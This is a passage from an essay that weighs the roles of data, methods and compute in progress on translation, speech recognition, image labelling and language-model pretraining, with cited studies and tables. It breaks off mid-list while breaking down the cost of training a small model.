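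Back-translation works poorly when the first model is too weak. Aycock and colleagues tried it on Kalamang, using text from the same set of 400 pairs. The machine-made pairs lowered the score for translation into Kalamang by 2.2 points and raised the score for translation into English by 3.0, far less than the human translations had added. Bansal and colleagues, who used much more data, likewise found that machine-made pairs flattened the learning curve.

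A good enough model can, however, improve on the data it starts with. Zebaze and colleagues used a large model to teach a small one to translate English into Xhosa. Training the small model on the large model's explanations of how to translate each sentence worked slightly worse than training it on the sentence pairs alone. But training it on improved translations raised its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 14 to 18, with the same number of pairs and the same training procedure. To produce these translations, the large model drafted and revised several versions for each sentence, and another program chose the best one, which was sometimes the original.

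Here thinking did improve translation, because the teacher model did the thinking while preparing the data. Even the original pairs came from a language model, which had composed the Xhosa sentences and translated them into English. But the method needs a teacher that already writes decent Xhosa, and it can only have learned that from text by Xhosa speakers.

Grammar books may also be more useful for generating new example sentences. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), models learned from sentences generated with the help of grammar books. The best setting raised the score for translating Kalamang into English by 8.8 points, to 21.5, but another lowered it by more than 5 points. Researchers still need genuine translations to find out which settings work.

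### Better methods with the same data

A translation system can score badly because it is poorly tuned rather than because it lacks data. Early neural systems did so badly with small datasets that many researchers thought they needed far more text than the older phrase-based systems. In 2019, Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that much of the problem came from using settings designed for large datasets. With settings suited to small ones, such as a smaller vocabulary, neural systems overtook phrase-based ones with far less data than earlier studies had suggested, and without any extra text.

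In a recent example, Šnajdr and colleagues trained two copies of a four-billion-parameter model on the same pairs from other languages, with dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages in the prompt. One copy learned to reproduce the human translations. The other used reinforcement learning, with higher scores for translations closer to the human ones.

On five languages that neither copy had trained on, the first copy averaged 9 points out of 100, the second 27, and the original model 18. The first copy did better on the languages in the training data, so it had learned those languages, while the second had learned how to use reference material. When the researchers removed the reference material, the second copy's advantage over the original model disappeared.

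Once a model knows both languages well, it may need little additional data. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning to translate Swiss legal texts, and the gains levelled off after about 1,500 training examples. The paper recommends choosing examples well over adding more.

### What has limited translation

When the method stayed fixed, more or better pairs usually improved translation, especially for languages that had few. Translation of widely used languages has less room to improve, at least on current tests. In Burkert and colleagues' tests, the average score for the languages with the most data rose only from 0.82 to 0.85 over the same two years.

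With the data fixed, better training methods sometimes helped as much as new data would have. Hestness and colleagues found that translation improves only slowly as training text is added, so a good new method is worth a large amount of extra text. Thinking for longer before each translation has helped much less, though strong models do gain something on difficult sentences.

Parliamentary translators, Bible translators, field linguists and paid professionals produced the original data. AI can now do much of the later work, including filtering sentence pairs, back-translating text and improving drafts. Only speakers of an undocumented language can supply its first sentences.

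Speakers may need to supply only a small amount of data. Kalamang has only about 3,300 known translation pairs, yet GPT-4.1 came close to the score of a linguist who had learned from the same sort of material. Scores rise with the share of words covered, so an automated researcher could also work out which sentences would be most useful for a speaker to translate.

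## Speech recognition

Speech recognition systems, which turn recorded speech into text, usually learn from recordings paired with transcripts. Recordings are plentiful in the major languages, but accurate transcripts take people a long time to write. Researchers have found two ways to avoid most of that work: a better method and a better source of data.

The main measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). Researchers compare a system's output with a correct transcript and count the substituted words (S), the missing words (D) and the added words (I). They then divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

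WER = (S + D + I) / N

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model that had not trained on German transcripts. The speaker said "was kommt als nächstes", German for "what comes next", and the model wrote "vas comt als nekstes". Three of the four words are wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 75%. The character error rate is only 27%, because six single-character changes would correct the output and the right answer has 22 characters, counting spaces. Studies of many languages often report character error rates, which are usually much lower than word error rates for the same output.

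### What transcripts cost

Transcribing an hour of English audio professionally takes three to six hours of work and costs $90 to $180, according to *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025). At those prices, transcribing 10,000 hours of speech would cost $900,000 to $1.8 million.

Transcribing other languages can take far longer. Diarra and colleagues measured transcription time for Bambara, a language of Mali that many people speak but few can read and write fluently. Their ten transcribers, working from home, needed about 36 hours per hour of audio, even though they only had to correct a machine's draft. Three of them needed about 30 hours when they worked under supervision in an office for a day. If a language has no writing system, a linguist may need 30 to 120 hours to write down the sounds in an hour of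 speech.

### More transcripts for the same model

In the mid-2010s, developers improved speech recognition largely by collecting more transcripts. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), at Baidu, measured the effect in *Deep Speech 2*. They trained a network with 68 million parameters on random samples of their English data and tested it on ordinary and noisy recordings.

| Hours of transcribed speech | WER, ordinary recordings | WER, noisy recordings |
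|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

On ordinary recordings, the first tenfold increase in data cut the error by more than half, and the second cut it by 39%. Hestness and colleagues later measured a roughly similar learning curve for speech, in which ten times the data halves the error.

Better designs helped too. The team increased the number of recurrent layers, which process the sound in sequence, from one to seven and added a technique that makes deep networks easier to train. The error fell from 13.6% to 9.5%, with the number of parameters fixed at 38 million. At the rate the error fell as training data grew from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, the same gain would have taken about five times as much data.

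Machines already did part of the data work. For 3,600 of the English hours, the team started with long recordings and unreliable transcripts. An existing speech model matched the words to the sound and cut the recordings into short clips. A second program, trained using several thousand clips that people had transcribed, then discarded clips whose transcripts did not match the audio. This filtering reduced the transcripts' error rate from 17% to 5% and kept more than half of the clips.

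On clean audiobook recordings, Deep Speech 2 got 5.3% of words wrong, slightly fewer than the 5.8% that paid online workers got wrong. But on speech recorded in noisy places, it got 21.8% wrong and the workers 11.8%. Amodei and colleagues suspected that the variety of speakers, microphones and background noise in the training data mattered as much as the number of hours.

### Learning from speech without transcripts

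In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues at Facebook (2020) found a way to train a speech recognition model mostly on untranscribed recordings. They hid about half of each recording, in stretches that averaged 0.3 seconds. For each hidden moment, the model had to pick out the correct sound from among 100 wrong ones taken from other hidden parts of the same recording. This stage needs no transcripts because the recording itself contains the right answer. The model then trained on a small amount of transcribed speech to learn which letters go with which sounds.

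The model was first trained on 53,200 hours of untranscribed audiobooks. After further training on only ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 short clips), it had a word error rate of 4.8% on clean audiobook recordings and 8.2% on harder ones.

Those results also depended on a separate language model, trained on a large collection of English text to learn which words tend to follow each other. The next table gives the error on clean speech with and without that model.

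| Transcribed speech | WER with the language model | WER without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.8% | 40.2% |
| 1 hour | 2.9% | 17.2% |
| 10 hours | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| 100 hours | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 960 hours | 1.8% | 2.2% |

With ten minutes of transcripts and no language model, the system got two words in five wrong. When it had a language model, the text used to train that model made up for most of the missing transcripts. This is possible in English but much harder in the many languages that have little written text.

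A comparison on equal data shows that this was still mainly a gain in method. In the best earlier approach, a model transcribed recordings and was then trained again on its better transcripts. With the same 100 hours of transcribed speech and the same 860 hours without transcripts, that approach had a WER of 4.2% on clean speech and wav2vec 2.0 had 2.3%. With only one hour of transcribed speech, wav2vec 2.0 still reached 3.9%, so the new method more than made up for having a hundredth of the transcribed speech, at least for English audiobooks.

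The method also made untranscribed speech, a cheap kind of data, more useful. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, increasing the untranscribed speech from 960 to 53,200 hours cut the error rate from 6.8% to 4.8%.

### Using transcripts from the web

OpenAI avoided the cost of transcripts for Whisper in a different way, by collecting 680,000 hours of audio that already had some kind of transcript on the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Transcribing that much audio at the professional rates for English would have cost roughly $60 million to $120 million. The web transcripts were free but of mixed quality, and older speech recognition systems had produced many of them.

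Radford and colleagues chose a standard transformer so that improvements in model design would not confuse the result. They put most of their effort into finding and filtering the data. For example, programs removed transcripts written entirely in capitals, since people seldom write that way. The team then trained a first version of the model, checked which sources it did worst on, and inspected those by hand.

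On clean audiobook speech, Whisper and a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had learned to transcribe from audiobooks both had a word error rate of 2.7%. But across 13 other tests, which included phone calls, meetings and dinner parties, Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%. Whisper's training data covered many kinds of speech, so Whisper counts as a gain in data, though more in coverage than in quantity.

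Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized models on random samples of the data and found that adding more hours of audio by itself no longer helped much in English.

| Hours in the training set | WER, English | WER, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The last step multiplied the data by 12.5 and lowered the English error by only one point. The models may have been too small or trained too briefly to use so much data, or they may have been close to the best accuracy possible. On 25 varied recordings, professional transcribers were at most about one percentage point better than Whisper. Other languages still had more to gain. Across languages, Radford and colleagues found that WER halved for every 16-fold increase in a language's transcribed audio.

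### Better results from less data

OpenAI did not publish Whisper's training data, so outsiders could not tell how much the filtering had contributed. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) built a public version in *OLMoASR*. They kept Whisper's model design, collected three million hours of English audio with web transcripts, and tried different filters. The table gives results for their smallest model, averaged over 14 tests. They tried each filter in the lower rows separately.

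| Filter | Hours left | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and transcript both in English | 2.01 million | 37.2% |
| No transcripts mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case | 1.37 million | 32.4% |
| No transcripts with repeated lines | 1.21 million | 22.7% |
| No transcripts that differ too much from a machine's transcript | 0.91 million | 20.7% |

The last filter removed more than half the data and cut the error by 44%. Adding more clean data made little difference. In a separate test with a slightly larger model, increasing the filtered speech from about 50,000 to one million hours lowered the WER by only 2.1 points. The total amount of training stayed the same, so the model went over the smaller sets more often. A larger model or longer training might have made better use of the extra hours.

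The finished OLMoASR models came close to Whisper's accuracy. At 769 million parameters, for instance, OLMoASR had a word error rate of 12.8%, compared with 12.4% for Whisper.

People found the rule about repeated lines by reading transcripts and noticing errors. But testing it required only a program and training runs of a model with 39 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. An automated researcher could test a great many such rules, so more thinking could have brought this large gain from data sooner.

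### Recording languages for the first time

Neither approach works for a language that nobody has recorded. Meta's Omnilingual ASR project therefore paid people to speak. Local organisations recruited native speakers, aiming to record ten people for an hour each in every language. The speakers answered questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances. By the time Meta trained its models, this had produced 3,350 hours of transcribed speech in 348 languages.

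Much of the difficulty was practical. The organisations could not find enough suitable speakers of some languages in time. Some speakers were not comfortable writing their own language, so typists prepared the transcripts, or someone wrote them by hand for others to type up elsewhere. Crowing roosters and strong wind spoiled some recordings. Speakers of 206 of the languages checked small samples and found that the recordings for 20 had the wrong language label.

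Adding public, licensed and partner collections brought Meta's transcribed speech to about 120,000 hours. Meta first trained the models on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts, using the wav2vec 2.0 method. The models cover more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recognition system had covered before.

Accuracy depends strongly on how much transcribed speech a language has. Keren and colleagues report that the largest model got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 95% of the languages with at least ten hours of transcribed speech, but in only 36% of those with less. Character error averaged 3.1% for languages with more than 50 hours and 18.0% for those with under ten. The tests may exaggerate the difference, because many languages appear only in clean studio recordings of a few speakers, while the new recordings contain natural speech and background noise.

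To measure what the new recordings contributed, the team trained one model with them and one without. For this test, the new recordings included some that volunteers had made for Mozilla's Common Voice project with Meta's support. In languages that had no other transcribed data, the new recordings cut the character error rate from 47.0% to 22.6%. In 13 languages that already had some, the rate fell from 39.5% to 11.5%, probably because the older data was mostly people reading aloud in quiet rooms.

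Better methods reduced the amount of transcribed speech each language needed. In one experiment, the team left 32 languages out of the transcribed training data, then gave a model ten transcribed clips of the relevant language along with each new recording. Its character error rate was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for the best model that received no examples. Further training on Luxembourgish alone, which had 8.5 hours of transcribed speech, cut the smallest model's character error rate in that language from 19.7% to 9.9%. This took about an hour on 32 GPUs.

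A larger model can also make up for some missing data. Google's Universal Speech Model learned from 12 million hours of untranscribed speech, nearly three times as much as Meta's models. But on a test in 102 languages, Meta's largest model had a character error rate of 6.2%, compared with 6.5% for Google's best version. Keren and colleagues at Meta attribute the lower error rate largely to the size of their model, which has over three times as many parameters as Google's.

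### What models can now do themselves

Models can transcribe speech to train other models, but the results depend on which transcripts developers keep. Radford and colleagues and Ngo and colleagues removed machine-made transcripts from their web data because mistakes in them can harm training. Yet an earlier approach that trained on a model's own output nearly matched wav2vec 2.0 when both had 960 hours of transcripts, though it did worse with 100 hours. Machine transcripts also worked well as a filter in OLMoASR, since a large disagreement between the machine transcript and the uploaded one usually means that the uploaded one belongs to something else.

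Automatic filters also make mistakes. Whisper's data seemed to include 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French or Spanish. Most of it was English speech that a language detector had misclassified as Welsh.

Models can also produce the speech. Diarra and colleagues cite an estimate that synthetic voice data in some African languages costs less than 1% as much as human recordings. But synthetic speech is less useful per hour. In *RO-N3WS* (2026), a study of Romanian, three hours of synthetic speech improved a Whisper model considerably, but less than three hours of real speech. An equal mix of the two came closer to the results from real speech, and did better than real speech alone on film dialogue. *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of Synthetic Speech Data for ASR Fine-tuning* (2026) also found that real recordings helped more in several Indian languages,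 and that cloned voices of real speakers worked better than standard synthetic voices.

Synthetic speech can also make a system look better than it is. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), one model had a WER of 2.1% on cloned children's voices and 16.4% on real children. A model trained instead on real recordings had a WER of 8.8% on the same real test. Synthetic speech can make a system look worse, too. *Synthetic Twins* (2026), a study of Turkish, cites earlier work in which 21% to 34% of the failures found with synthetic speech did not occur with human speech. An automated researcher who relied on synthetic tests could therefore spend effort on the wrong problems.

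Generating speech in a new language also requires recordings. Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenBibleTTS* that a few well-recorded languages still dominate speech synthesis. They used recordings of the Bible to train voices in 37 neglected languages. Synthetic speech can add to a small collection of recordings, but people have to make the original ones.

### How far thinking could replace the data

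When systems had only hundreds or a few thousand hours of transcribed speech, adding more brought large gains without any change in method. In English, adding more later helped only a little, while filtering the data and using more varied recordings still helped a great deal. A better method also helped, as wav2vec 2.0 nearly halved the error on clean speech using the same data. Much of the apparent need for transcripts came from not having a good way to learn without them.

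The original data came from audiobook readers, people who captioned videos for their own audiences, paid transcribers and native speakers. An AI could now do most of the aligning and filtering, and much of the transcription in major languages. It could probably also have found OLMoASR's filters and tested many alternatives to wav2vec 2.0, given enough compute.

Automated AI research could not have recorded the 348 languages in Meta's collection, but the remaining human work is limited. Diarra and colleagues estimate that roughly 3,000 languages have an established writing system, and Meta's models do not cover about 1,400 of them. Transcribing ten hours of speech in each of those, at 36 hours of work per hour of speech, would take about 500,000 hours, or a year's work for 250 people. Ten hours is often too little for good accuracy, and some of these languages may have very few people who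 can write them. But teams could work on all of them at once, and better methods would make each hour of speech more useful.

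## Image recognition

An image classifier names what a photograph shows. Until the late 2000s, researchers trained classifiers on small collections that people had labelled by hand. Three widely used collections held between 9,000 and 37,000 images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Meta has since built a collection with more than a billion labels that no person checked.

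### How ImageNet was built

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li led the ImageNet project, which began in 2007. The team took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, so that "husky" comes under "dog". It downloaded candidate pictures from search engines, and people then had to remove the wrong ones.

The original plan was to have 10,000 images in each of 40,000 categories and to check each image three times. A person can check about two images a second, so, as the ImageNet team (2017) explained in a retrospective, the checking would take

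40,000 × 10,000 × 3 / 2 = 600 million seconds

or about 19 years without a break. The team also considered letting algorithms do part of the labelling, but thought that machine-made labels could only be as good as the best algorithms of the time.

The ImageNet project used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part. ImageNet had no images in July 2008, three million by that December and more than 11 million by April 2010, according to History of Data Science's *ImageNet*. *ImageNet* (Deng et al., 2009) presented an early version with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories.

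Several workers judged each image. Two might be enough for a cat, while a miniature husky might need ten. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that 99.7% of the labels in a sample were correct. The labeling was also cheap. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) repeated the procedure, with one worker per image, for the 1.28 million training photographs in ImageNet's best-known subset. The labels cost $24,000, or about two cents each. Ten workers per image would have cost $240,000.

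Workers can also judge images independently, so a thousand of them can do in a day what would take one worker almost three years. Once the team had found enough workers, the labelling went quickly.

### The 2012 breakthrough

From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed every year to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won by a wide margin, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts. Their network, AlexNet, cut the top-5 error from 26% to 15.3%, according to Papernotes' *ImageNet*.

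AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that detects the same small visual patterns anywhere in a picture. Researchers had used such networks to read handwritten digits since 1989. Krizhevsky and colleagues made theirs much larger, added some newer techniques, and trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips made for video games. Results from the earlier contests and some rough arithmetic suggest what each ingredient would have done alone.

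- **ImageNet.** Entrants in 2010 and 2011 already had the ImageNet photographs. They used older methods, and the best of them still had a top-5 error of about 26%.
- **The network.** Without ImageNet, it would have had to learn from tens of thousands of images. Spread over 1,000 categories, 37,000 images come to 37 each, barely more than the 25 or so below which Hestness and colleagues' image models learned almost nothing.
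- **The chips.** They would have made the older methods faster, probably without making them much more accurate. Training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the figure used by Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, so the two chips together did about a trillion operations a second. An ordinary desktop processor was perhaps a tenth as fast. One training run would have taken about two months, and designing a network takes many runs.

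The breakthrough in image recognition needed data, algorithms and suitable chips. The chips became available at about the same time as ImageNet, so Wissner-Gross's dates don't show that data alone was the last missing piece.

Some better methods could have helped much earlier. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 digit-reading network with modern techniques. Erdil and Besiroglu note that this more than halved its error without more data or compute. But a small transformer, a much newer design, did badly when limited to as little compute as the 1989 network used. An automated researcher in 1989 might therefore have found some of today's ideas useful but been unable to see the value of others.

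### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to measure how much compute, algorithms and data had each contributed to progress on ImageNet. They collected results from more than a hundred networks and fitted this formula to them:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is effective compute, which rises with training compute and with the year of the method. D is effective data, which rises with the number of training images and with the year of the method. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the two parts are multiplied together, unlimited compute cannot fully make up for too little data.

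For AlexNet, the fitted formula gives an accuracy of 61%, counting only the model's first guess. With ten times the compute it gives 66%, and with ten times as many images only 62%.

Dividing the credit is harder when several inputs change together. Suppose AlexNet gets ten times the compute and five years' worth of better methods. According to the formula, better methods alone would raise its accuracy from 60.7% to 73.2%, more compute alone would raise it to 66.4%, and both together would raise it to 76.7%. The credit each change gets depends on which comes first. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, solve this by averaging each change's contribution over all possible orders.

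| Order of the changes | Gain from better methods | Gain from more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Methods first | 12.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Compute first | 10.3 points | 5.8 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 11.4 points | 4.7 points |

In this example, methods get 71% of the credit and compute 29%. With data as a third input there are six orders to average.

On this basis, Epoch AI attributes about 45% of progress on ImageNet to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. The shares vary a lot with the networks compared. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a network from 2015, algorithms account for 65% of the progress, compute for 35% and data for none. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a very large network from 2022, algorithms account for 42%, compute for 44% and data for 15%.

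Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or a hundredfold gain over five years. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a five-year gain of anywhere from fivefold to more than 30,000-fold. An earlier study by OpenAI researchers, which measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, found a doubling every 16 months. Such estimates depend heavily on the target accuracy. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halves about every eight months, while the compute needed for 88% halves in less than a month.

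### Why data gets so little of the credit

Researchers who compete on a benchmark usually train on the images that come with it, so the amount of data stays the same and can't explain why results improved. For this reason, data accounts for none of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50, although neither network could have learned much without ImageNet. When Erdil and Besiroglu compared ResNet-50 or a similar network with later ones trained on larger datasets, data accounted for between 21% and 28% of the progress.

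Erdil and Besiroglu's formula also measures data only by the number of images. If developers had removed bad images or corrected wrong labels, the formula would have credited the improvement to algorithms. Even the effect of the number of images is uncertain, because that number varied so little that they had to build in assumptions to keep the estimates realistic. They found that over three-quarters of the gain from algorithms came from saving compute rather than data. But their estimate of the yearly change in data efficiency ranged from a 47% loss to a 134% gain.

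Shapley values can also mislead when inputs are complements. Suppose a new dataset and a new network each achieve nothing alone but together raise accuracy by ten points. Whichever is added second gets credit for all ten points, so averaging over the two orders gives each five. Yet removing either one would lose all ten. A 10% share for data therefore does not mean that 90% of the progress would have happened without more data.

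### Changing only the data

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a contest to choose the best training data, rather than the usual contest to build the best model. Everyone had to use the same training code and the same amount of compute. The models followed the design of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions. Such a model classifies a photograph by picking the category name that fits it best, so it can be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels.

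The team collected 12.8 billion pictures with captions from the web and compared ways of filtering them. These are the results for its largest models, which all had the same design and were trained on 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats.

| Data kept | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average score on 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1 |
| English captions that match the picture (an earlier public filter) | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6 |
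| The 30% of pairs that match best | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0 |
| The best-matching 30%, if the picture also resembles ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3 |

Filtering out 89% of the training data raised accuracy on ImageNet by 6.9 points. A model with the same design and compute scored lower, at 75.5%, when trained on OpenAI's dataset. A larger model trained on another public collection with nine times as much compute also scored lower, at 78.5%. The average over all 38 tests rose by less, 4.2 points, probably because the best filter favoured pictures like those in the ImageNet test. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* later made a similar comparison for text.

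Programs did all this filtering, but they relied on earlier human work. They used OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on captions people wrote, to measure how well each caption matched its image, and they used ImageNet's photographs as examples of the kind of picture to keep.

An automated researcher could search for such filters, though it would need a lot of compute. A single training run in DataComp took between 4 and about 40,000 hours of graphics chip time, depending on its scale. The small runs were a useful but imperfect guide to the large ones. At the smallest scale, the filter that eventually won did worse than keeping the best-matching 30%.

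### Models that help to label their own training data

The web has many images with captions but few with more detailed labels. In segmentation, a model has to mark exactly which pixels belong to an object, an area called a mask. People rarely draw masks for their own purposes, so Meta had to make them for its Segment Anything Model (SAM).

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) collected masks with a "data engine". A model proposes masks, people correct them, and developers retrain the model on the results so that its next proposals need less correction. At first, annotators clicked on an object and fixed the model's mask. The team retrained the model six times during this stage, and the time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. Masks in COCO, an older collection, had taken about 90 seconds each.

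Next, the model filled in the easier objects and people outlined the rest, which took 34 seconds per mask because those objects were harder. After people had helped make 10.2 million masks, the model made 1.1 billion more by itself, and a program discarded the unreliable ones. At 14 seconds each, 1.1 billion masks would have taken people 4.3 million hours, or a year's work for more than 2,000 people.

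*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to video, where a label has to follow an object from frame to frame. The model outlined about 70% of the objects in the new dataset without help, but people still checked every result.

SAM 3 has the harder task of finding every object in an image that matches a phrase such as "striped cat". In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) also automated much of the checking of the training data. People first checked 4.3 million pairs of an image and a phrase, judging whether each mask was good and whether any matching object was missing. The team then trained language models on these judgements to do the checking, leaving people to correct the images that failed. The set grew to 146 million pairs.

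The table gives the human time per label. The labels differ, so the times are comparable only within a row.

| Label | Time at first | Time in later stages | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM: one mask | 34 seconds | 14 seconds, 34 for harder objects, then none | People, then a program |
| SAM 2: one video frame | 37.8 seconds | 7.4, then 4.5 seconds | People |
| SAM 3: one phrase in an image | 90 seconds | 50 seconds with human checkers, 23 with AI checkers | Increasingly AI |
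| SAM 3: one phrase in a video | 38 minutes | 54 minutes | People |

The AI checkers were about as accurate as people. On whether a mask was good, they agreed with the majority of human annotators 77.7% of the time, compared with 75% for a single person. On whether anything was missing, the AI checkers agreed with the majority 81.1% of the time and a single person 81.8%. Meta then used the system without people to make another 1.4 billion masks. The set that people helped make contains 52 million, so AI alone checked about 96% of the masks in the two sets.

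Most of the time saved was on phrases that match nothing in the image, which make up 88.5% of the pairs. The time for those fell from 71 seconds to 6, while phrases that do match something still took 152 seconds, down from 236. Matching phrases now take up about three-quarters of the remaining human time because people still have to correct their masks. Cutting the 6 seconds to zero would lower the average only from 23 seconds to about 17.

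In video, the model's proposals made the work 40% slower, because checking and correcting them took people longer than starting from scratch. However, people found 9% more objects with the proposals.

### What the new labels were worth

Meta has also compared the effects of better data and better methods. When Ravi and colleagues trained SAM 2 on the same images as the first SAM, its new design raised the average score for outlining an object after one click from 58.1 to 58.9 and made the model six times faster. Training the new design on a larger mix of images and videos added about three points. On nine video tests, adding Meta's new data to existing public datasets raised the average score from 59.7 to 71.8, with the same design and number of training steps.

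For SAM 3, a new component that first decides whether the object is in the picture added 1.5 points. In a separate test, adding the AI-labelled data to existing datasets gained about 9 points, and adding the data that people had helped to make gained another 14.6. Carion and colleagues tested only a few design changes, so these figures don't show that methods in general matter less than data. Meta changed the method again in SAM 3.1, released in March 2026, which follows several objects through a video much faster with no loss of accuracy.

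Another test bears on the ImageNet team's view that machine-made labels can only match existing algorithms. Carion and colleagues kept all pictures of food and drink out of the training of SAM 3 and its checkers, then had this system label such pictures by itself. With enough of these pictures, a model trained on the machine's labels did about as well as one trained on human-corrected labels, and better than the system that had made the labels. But the machine-made labels were clearly worse than the human-corrected ones when the training mix lacked human-checked data on other subjects.

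The savings are smaller on unfamiliar images. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) found that the first SAM saved 94% of the labelling time on images with clear outlines but only 33% on chest X-rays. *Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026) found that an adapted version saved an expert about 60% of the time needed to outline avalanches in radar images. SAM 3 still performs poorly on aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images, although a small amount of human-labelled data improves it quickly.

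### How far AI could have replaced the labellers

Better-chosen and more varied training images have brought large gains even when the method stayed the same. A benchmark that comes with its own training set cannot measure those gains. Better networks have also brought large gains on fixed data, much of them by saving compute. More thinking about each image can help too. When Carion and colleagues had AI checkers review SAM 3's answers, its score rose from 54.0 to 62.3, compared with 72.8 for people. However, the checkers had been trained on their own set of human judgements, so this gain also depended on more data.

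People took the photographs, wrote the captions and supplied the first labels. AI could now do most of the labelling for everyday images. ImageNet's workers sorted through about 160 million candidate images. SAM 3 takes about 30 milliseconds per image on one chip, so a hundred such chips could process them all in about 13 hours, though it would make mistakes on the finer categories.

No such model could have existed in 2008. SAM 3 was trained partly on ImageNet, and its checkers learned from millions of human decisions. An automated researcher at that time would also have had to hire people to label images. It might have thought of using crowd workers, data engines or graphics chips sooner. Thousands of people could label images at once, so the labelling itself would probably have delayed it by months rather than decades.

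## Pretraining of language models

Pretraining needs no labellers, because people have already written the text for other reasons. Developers can improve pretraining by gathering more text, choosing better text, or changing the model and the way they train it. Most estimates of software progress combine the gains from better text and better methods, so they don't show how much each contributed.

### How fast software has improved

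In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. Ho has since reviewed later estimates for Epoch AI and now guesses about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 50. The newer guess also covers training after pretraining. Over six years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to about 700-fold and a tenfold gain to a millionfold.

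The ranges are wide because the records are poor. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and models soon get nearly full marks on most tests, so few tests can track progress for long. One way to estimate progress is to pick a score and measure how much the compute needed to reach it has fallen. Only a handful of models are near each score, so the estimate can be absurd. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

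The other way is to fit a formula to many models at once. The 2024 study did this, assuming that every company's software was equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill has since argued that the true growth could be up to nine times slower than the study estimated.

Ho also questions the high estimates because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, don't look different enough to explain a millionfold gain. Ho's two possible explanations are that much of the gain came from better data and that a few changes in method help more as models use more compute.

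### The argument that most of it is data

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, that much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress is really better data. The main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. Millidge says their designs and training methods are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger collection that included huge amounts of machine-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to the tasks developers use to test their models.

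Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. Llama 2 may well be better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. If Millidge is right, some of the measured progress comes from training for the tests, and forecasts that assume the same progress on untested skills are too optimistic.

The essay relied on experience rather than measurements. To settle the question, it proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each of those years, with compute held fixed, and seeing whether the change in design or the change in data matters more.

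Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, attempted a rough division in February 2026, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes splits this 600-fold fall into four factors:

- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 5 from better learning algorithms
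- 2.5 from using the chips more efficiently
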